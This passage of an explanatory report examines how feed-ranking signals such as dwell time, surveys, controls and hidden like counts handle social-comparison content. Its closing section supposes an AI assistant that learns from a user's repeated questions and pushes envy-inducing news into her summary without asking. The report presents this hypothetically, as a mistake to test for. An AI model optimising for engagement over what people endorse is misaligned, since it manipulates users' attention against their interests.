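Creators respond to rewards in other settings. Chaney and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon make programmes based on what their customers watch. Lerman cites research in which social media users adapted their posts towards what got high engagement, which in that case was hostility towards political opponents. The Lindström experiment on likes measured when people posted, not what they posted about. None of this work tested whether people post more comparison content after an app rewards it.

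Researchers usually test ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first feed. This test would understate the effect of ranking if creators had already changed what they post in response to it. Suppose they had doubled the share of comparison posts from 20 to 40 percent. If researchers then switched a user to a newest-first feed, that user would still see 40 percent, because both feeds draw on the same posts.

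### The evidence for each link

Researchers have tested most of these links somewhere, but seldom with comparison content.

| Link | Evidence about comparison content | Evidence about other content |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement leads the app to show more of the same | TikTok feeds differed greatly between people with and without eating disorders, which suggests the link but does not prove it | The MusicLab experiment shows it for popularity rankings, and the sleep campaign supports it |
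| Seeing more of something lowers mood or causes envy | The Krasnova surveys show only a correlation | Kelly and Sharot showed that negative pages lower mood |
| Envy or low mood leads to more looking or checking | The Hill experiments link envy with closer attention, and depression predicted later checking | Reading negative pages led people to choose more of them |
| People post more of what gets attention | Inferred | Research on political hostility supports it |
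| The app's response to someone's looking makes them look more | Inferred | The sleep campaign raised use for weeks, probably by revealing tastes people already had |

Even if each of these links holds, together they may not form a loop, because one may work against another. Envy could make a user more likely to stop on each comparison post but also make her open the app less often. Suppose her chance of stopping on a comparison post rises from 0.40 to 0.52, but she sees 75 of them a week instead of 100. She then stops on 39 posts a week, one fewer than before. An app that counted her stops would find no loop, even though she is now more likely to stop on each comparison post.

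## Signals that come closer to what users endorse

A company can ask people whether they are glad to have seen a post, but it can ask about only a tiny share of posts, and a ranking model needs a number for every post it might show. Companies therefore train a model on the answers they collect and use it to predict how people would answer about the other posts.

### Predicting survey answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta surveys people who watch Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Each day, the app picks viewing sessions at random and asks people how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta turns each answer into a yes or a no and weights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who tend not to reply. A small model then learns to predict the answer, mostly from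 the main ranking model's predictions about that person and that video. Meta adds the predicted chance of a yes as one more term in the formula that orders the feed.

The new model predicts people's answers correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.5 percent for Meta's earlier rules of thumb. When it classes a video as a match, the viewer agrees 63.2 percent of the time, up from 48.3 percent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. These are Meta's own figures.

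This might do little about envy, because the question is about interest. The woman on the train could truthfully give her classmate's promotion a 5, since it concerns her field and someone she knows. Her answer would support the same conclusion as her dwell time. The model's inputs are also a problem, because envy and liking can produce the same behaviour.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", which comes closer to asking what they endorse. They can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5 percent of views and that fewer than 2 percent of people respond. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. So few answers would hardly affect the model if they were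 mixed in with all the clicks and watch times.

The researchers therefore gave the answers their own part of the model, which the behavioural data cannot overwrite. It learns from pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other. If it scores them $s^+$ and $s^-$, its penalty for that pair is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}}$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores the two videos equally, 0.13 if it scores the better one higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the worse one higher by 2. Training reduces these penalties, and a further term pushes the main model towards the order that this part has learned. A few answers can then affect the ranking of videos that nobody was asked about.

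In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent, and watch time rose by about half a percent. So neither company had to give up engagement to get better answers. This is encouraging, but it could also mean that the answers mostly repeat what engagement had already shown. Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by confirming that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others. This is a sensible way to check that people answer seriously, but for comparison content, the useful answers are the exceptions, where someone watches to the end and then says they were dissatisfied.

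The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou's can appear while the video is still playing, once someone has watched seven seconds or half of it. Colin, who looks at a colleague's raise in the evening and broods about it until bedtime, might say he was satisfied and change his mind an hour later.

Another option is to ask users beforehand how much they will like something. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film-rating site, who guessed how they would rate particular films. One guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. However, most requests for a guess went unanswered, and the members who felt surest were somewhat too optimistic. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the specific film. This is a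 problem for feeds, because users can't guess how they will feel about a classmate's news without being told what it is.

### Ranking Twitter posts by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues, whose Twitter experiment found that engagement ranking favoured angry and hostile posts, also tested ranking posts by people's answers. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the posts in random order. Because everyone rated both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

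For each post, participants said what emotions the author had expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged which side the post favoured, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and how it made them feel about each side. Overall, they preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking chose to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations. Among political posts, they preferred those in the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent were hostile to the other side, compared with 38 percent.

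The researchers then built a third feed from the same posts, about twenty for each person. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts than Twitter's ranking.

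But hostility fell almost entirely because people saw fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on their own. Attacks on their opponents did not become less common. If a reader's feed contains five posts attacking her side and five attacking the other, and she rejects the five attacking hers, the number of hostile posts halves, but all the remaining ones attack the other side.

The researchers found a partial remedy. Many posts tied because there were only three possible answers, so the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side. This satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, while greatly reducing divisive content and avoiding the one-sided feed. But all of this was a simulation in which nobody used the new feeds, and the researchers could rearrange only about twenty posts per person, half of which had been chosen for engagement.

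Ranking by stated preference could affect comparison content in a similar way. People might reject news of peers who are ahead of them and ask for posts that make them look good. Their feeds would upset them less, but Ruth, who learned from a colleague's post that she was underpaid, might never have found out. An app could use the same remedy and move comparison posts down only when a person has no preference either way.

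### Separating temptation from lasting value

What people choose and how they rate it afterwards may tell a company more together than either does alone. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that every item has two qualities for a given person. Its enrichment, $u$, is what the person really gets from it, and its temptation, $v$, is its pull in the moment. Both affect choices and ratings, but in different proportions:

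$$\text{choice score} = \lambda_C\, u + (1 - \lambda_C)\, v$$

$$\text{rating score} = \lambda_F\, u + (1 - \lambda_F)\, v$$

They assume that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, because people think more when they rate something than when they pick it. Once a company has estimated the two proportions, it can solve two equations for the two unknown qualities. Here are two invented posts, with $\lambda_C = 0.25$ and $\lambda_F = 0.75$.

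| | Choice score | Rating score | Enrichment | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion post | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Pottery post | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

She is more likely to click on the promotion, but the pottery is worth more to her. That doesn't mean the app should always show her the pottery, because she might do something else instead of looking at it. Similarly, one of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched.

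Suppose her alternative is a gambling app with a choice score of 5.5 and an enrichment of 1. If the feed offers pottery, she gambles and gets 1. If it offers the promotion, she reads it and gets 3, so the promotion is the better post to show. Now suppose the alternative is phoning a friend, which has the same choice score but an enrichment of 9. The promotion would keep her from calling, so pottery is now the better post to show. The researchers prove that a company that knew all these values would do best by always recommending the item that leaves the person with the most expected enrichment, whether from that item or from whatever they do instead.

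Their method beat simpler ones in simulations with 1,000 invented users and in simulations based on real film ratings from MovieLens. The MovieLens data didn't include clicks, so the researchers simulated them. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They say the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than Instagram or Facebook, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as it appears. It might still apply to profile visits, because people choose which profiles to open.

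Social comparison could undermine the assumption that ratings reflect what users value. If Colin gives Helen's post a low rating out of spite, the model will conclude that the post was tempting but worthless, even if he was glad to learn what she earns. If the woman on the train likes her classmate's post out of politeness, and the app counts likes as ratings, the model will conclude that she valued the post even if she didn't.

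### Whether people come back

A company can also train a model to predict whether someone will return to the app, which doesn't require asking them anything. Anwar and colleagues cite work that uses the probability of return as a sign of long-term satisfaction. The idea is that someone may keep scrolling tonight on impulse, but they are less likely to come back for something they didn't value.

Social comparison could make people more likely to return to an app within days. Suppose 60 percent of people who see a post about a classmate's promotion reopen the app the next day, some to see who has congratulated him, compared with 50 percent of people who see a post about pottery. A model trained on next-day returns would favour the promotion post. Such posts might also lead more people to quit within six months, but next-day data would not capture that.

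Randomly assigning users to different ranking formulas avoids that problem. A company could give less weight to dwell time for one group, leave another group's feed alone and count how many in each still used the app six months later. It would learn which formula kept more people without having to work out which posts made others leave, although some people would still stay only because their friends did.

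Published tests have been much shorter. In Kuaishou's seven-day test, the measure of user retention rose by about 0.04 percent. Meta reports that its survey model improved retention on Reels, but doesn't say by how much. We can't tell much from either result about whether people would endorse having returned.

### Controls and topic settings

Controls let people correct a feed without waiting for a survey. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics it infers a person is interested in and lets them ask for more or less of each. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has since updated, says the feature began with Reels and reached Explore in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Some posts now have a label showing which interest led Instagram to recommend them. The announcement doesn't report how many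 people use the feature or whether they prefer their feeds afterwards. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) was surprised at how quickly the recommendations seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding.

Asking for fewer posts on a topic is a poor way to reduce social comparison. The woman on the train wants to see less of people from her year doing better than she is, and those posts span many topics. If she asked for fewer posts about careers, she might lose useful advice about asking for a raise and still see another classmate's new house.

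Few people use such controls. In *Compass*, a study of a system they built for YouTube Shorts, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) attribute this partly to settings pages that people forget about and partly to buttons whose effects they can't see. Some TikTok users say that "not interested" fails to stop the videos they are trying to avoid. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to test such controls in TikTok's mobile app with artificial accounts. It cautions that a control can have a measurable effect and still do less than people expect.

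Some people change how they use an app to steer what it shows them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some clicked on posts to get more of the same, or hurried past videos to see fewer like them. One way to escape a repetitive feed was to skip videos they would normally enjoy. A quick skip can therefore be a deliberate way to ask for fewer such posts, and the woman might skip her classmate's news because she has decided to stop looking. If the app treats the skip as a sign of boredom, it is wrong about her reason but still shows her fewer such posts, as she wanted.

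### Re-ranking by a written request

Language models make it possible to ask for things that no topic list contains. In the system that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe in *CTRL-Rec*, a person writes a request, and a language model judges how well each item would satisfy it. That judgment becomes another term in the ranking formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{engagement score} + w \times \text{match with the request}$$

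In the earlier example using X's weights, the promotion post scored 0.155 and the pottery post 0.125. Suppose the woman asks for less news about people's careers and more about making things, and the model rates the match with her request at 0.1 for the promotion and 0.9 for the pottery. The pottery post ranks first if the weight on this match, $w$, is above 0.0375. At 0.03 the promotion post would still rank first, so whoever sets the weight decides how much her request counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could let users set it.

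Asking a language model about millions of items would take too long, so the researchers trained a faster model to imitate its judgments on 220,000 simulated examples. In their experiments, they combined each item's place in the two rankings instead of adding the scores, because this worked better. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, with no loss of engagement. Choosing a film is more deliberate than scrolling past a classmate's news, so the results may not carry over to feeds.

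Compass prompts people for requests while they browse. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It then inserts and removes videos directly, and simulates clicks and viewing so that YouTube's own system learns the preference too. Barua and colleagues tested it for ten days with 15 people, seven of whom used a version in which they had to initiate requests themselves.

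People with the full version revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 percent of the feed with the full version and 20.3 percent without it. They took up 58.7 percent of viewing time with the full version and 21.0 percent without it. The researchers call the results suggestive because the groups were tiny and came from a university. Participants also wrote mostly about topics and seldom about habits such as compulsive use, so they might never mention wanting fewer posts that make them compare themselves with others unless Compass asked.

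Comparison can also enter through the request itself. Someone who asks for posts that will inspire her to work harder may get a feed full of other people's job promotions, which matches her request exactly but makes her miserable. Ranking posts by more general values could have the same effect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the values expressed in posts on X, and re-ranked people's own feeds accordingly. A person who valued ambition might see more of her classmates' successes. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds on the social network Bluesky from written instructions, so there she could at least add that she doesn't want to hear about people she knows.

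Companies may worry that such re-ranking would reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test several re-ranking methods meant to reduce polarisation on Facebook, Reddit and X. Taken together, the methods reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The effect therefore depends on the app, so a company can't assume that people will spend less time on its app if it moves away from its current formula.

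### What happened when Instagram hid like counts

A company can change what people see on posts instead of how it ranks them. In November 2019, Facebook and Instagram announced Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let people see the count on their own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard working paper based on internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, follows the project from its tests to its release. The project aimed to make posting less stressful and reduce negative social comparison. The documents also mention improving the company's reputation.

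People in the Instagram test cared less about likes and reported positive effects on themselves and others. This is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in wellbeing, because they could see what had changed and may have guessed why. Caring less about likes also doesn't mean comparing less, because people can still compare their own bodies or kitchens with the ones in a photograph.

The test cost Instagram about 1 percent of revenue, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Ad clicks fell by 0.9 percent, and engagement fell among teenagers and users overall. Some people missed the like counts, which had helped them decide what was worth reading. One participant said he would normally scroll past a meme but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes.

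Facebook tested hidden like counts only in Australia. Teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had worried little about getting likes, and hiding the counts did not reduce that worry. The estimated loss of revenue was 0.23 percent, with a margin of error ten times that size, so the test could not establish whether revenue fell.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended releasing Daisy on Instagram. They described this as a judgment call that their findings did not strongly support, and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against releasing it on Facebook, where teenagers made up only about 5 percent of users. The Instagram release, planned for March 2020, did not go ahead. In another internal document, Meta weighed releasing Daisy after further work against blocking it for missing commercial targets, including revenue.

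Instagram finally released hidden like counts in May 2021, as a setting that people had to turn on themselves. The company said that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others annoying. That is a fair reason to offer a choice, but it doesn't explain why the counts should be visible by default. The default probably decided what most people got, just as far more employees join a pension plan when their firm enrols them automatically. The Harvard paper concludes that Meta put commercial interests first. The leaked documents support this in part, but the evidence that hiding counts helped users was also modest.

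Daisy hid like counts from users, but a ranking model could still count every like, predict the next one and move popular posts to the top. Someone who saw Maya's holiday post first every morning could guess that it was doing well. If Instagram had instead stopped using likes in its ranking but left the counts visible, the order of posts would have changed, but people could still have compared their like counts.

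Changing the display can also change what the model learns, because the display affects behaviour and the model learns from behaviour. If hiding like counts stops people from reading memes just because a hundred thousand others liked them, dwell time becomes a slightly better guide to what interests them. But hiding the counts can't correct what the model infers from a long look at a post about a classmate's promotion, because that post hurts whether or not its like count is visible.

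### How to check a signal for comparison

A company can test a signal for this fault without rebuilding its feed. It could check dwell time, for example, in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of posts that people looked at for a long time, both comparison posts and others.
2. Show each person the post again the next day, and ask whether they are glad to have seen it and whether they want more like it.
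3. Ask separately whether it made them compare themselves with anyone, since a post about a kitchen may do so for one person and not for another.
4. Compare the answers for the two kinds of post.
5. If people are less often glad to have seen comparison posts, give long looks at those posts less weight.

Suppose a company gets answers about 2,000 long looks and also knows from an earlier survey how often each person compares themselves with others.

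| Long looks at | Answers | Glad to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison posts, by people who rarely compare | 500 | 375 (75%) |
| Comparison posts, by people who often compare | 500 | 175 (35%) |
| Other posts | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

People were glad to have seen 55 percent of the comparison posts and 80 percent of the others. With samples this large, the 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the figures had been 78 and 80 percent, comparison would not have been a particular problem for dwell time.

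The company reweights the signal by multiplying the chance of a long look by the share of people who are glad they saw the post. If a comparison post holds the attention of 40 percent of people and another post holds 30 percent, their scores become 0.22 and 0.24, and the other post moves ahead. But using this average weight for everyone would take comparison posts away from people who like them and still show too many to people they trouble. The comparison post should score 0.30 and stay first for people who rarely compare themselves with others, and score 0.14 for people who often do.

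Missing answers could skew the result. If only half the people asked about comparison posts reply, and 55 percent of those who reply are glad, the true figure could be as low as 27.5 percent if none of the others were glad, or as high as 77.5 percent if all of them were. Weighting the answers, as Meta does, helps when the company knows how people who don't reply differ from those who do, such as in age or time spent on the app. It helps less if people don't reply because they are ashamed of having looked.

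Asking people only about posts they looked at for a long time misses posts they scrolled past but would have been glad to read, so the company should ask about some of those too. After changing the weights, it should test the new formula on randomly chosen users and repeat the questions, because people will now be seeing different posts.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) already makes a general version of this comparison, using Kuaishou's questionnaire to measure how far a ranking based on predicted behaviour differs from one based on people's answers. Calculating that gap separately for posts that prompt social comparison and for other posts would show whether social comparison widens it.

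### Assistants that learn what people like

An AI assistant that remembers what someone asks about can make the same mistake as a feed. If the woman on the train asks three times in a week what her classmate's company does, the assistant might start putting news about him at the top of her morning summary. Unlike most feeds, the assistant could ask her whether she wants it there.

Lazar and colleagues propose replacing feeds with language-model agents that search the web for whatever serves a person's stated goals. Each agent would keep a record of the person's preferences that the person could read and correct, and it wouldn't need a log of their clicks. In one example, an agent keeps track of friends across several social networks so that the user doesn't have to scroll through them all. If a user is prone to status-checking, the agent would do the checking for her. She might be grateful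 for a short weekly summary in place of forty profile visits, or she might find it harder to stop caring how other people were doing. Lazar and colleagues argue for this design but do not report a test of it. They also expect that if only the existing companies build these agents, the agents will probably inherit the incentives of today's feeds.

A developer could adopt a rule that its assistant should serve what people would endorse and not try to keep them talking. The rule alone would not prevent the mistake, because the assistant would still have to work out what a particular person would endorse. Testers could check whether it does by giving it two invented histories with the same number of questions about the classmate. In one, the woman mentions she is preparing to ask for a raise. In the other, she says she wishes she could stop looking him up. An assistant that followed the rule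 would offer updates only in the first case. In a harder test, she would give no reason for her questions, and the assistant would pass if it asked her before adding his news to her summary.
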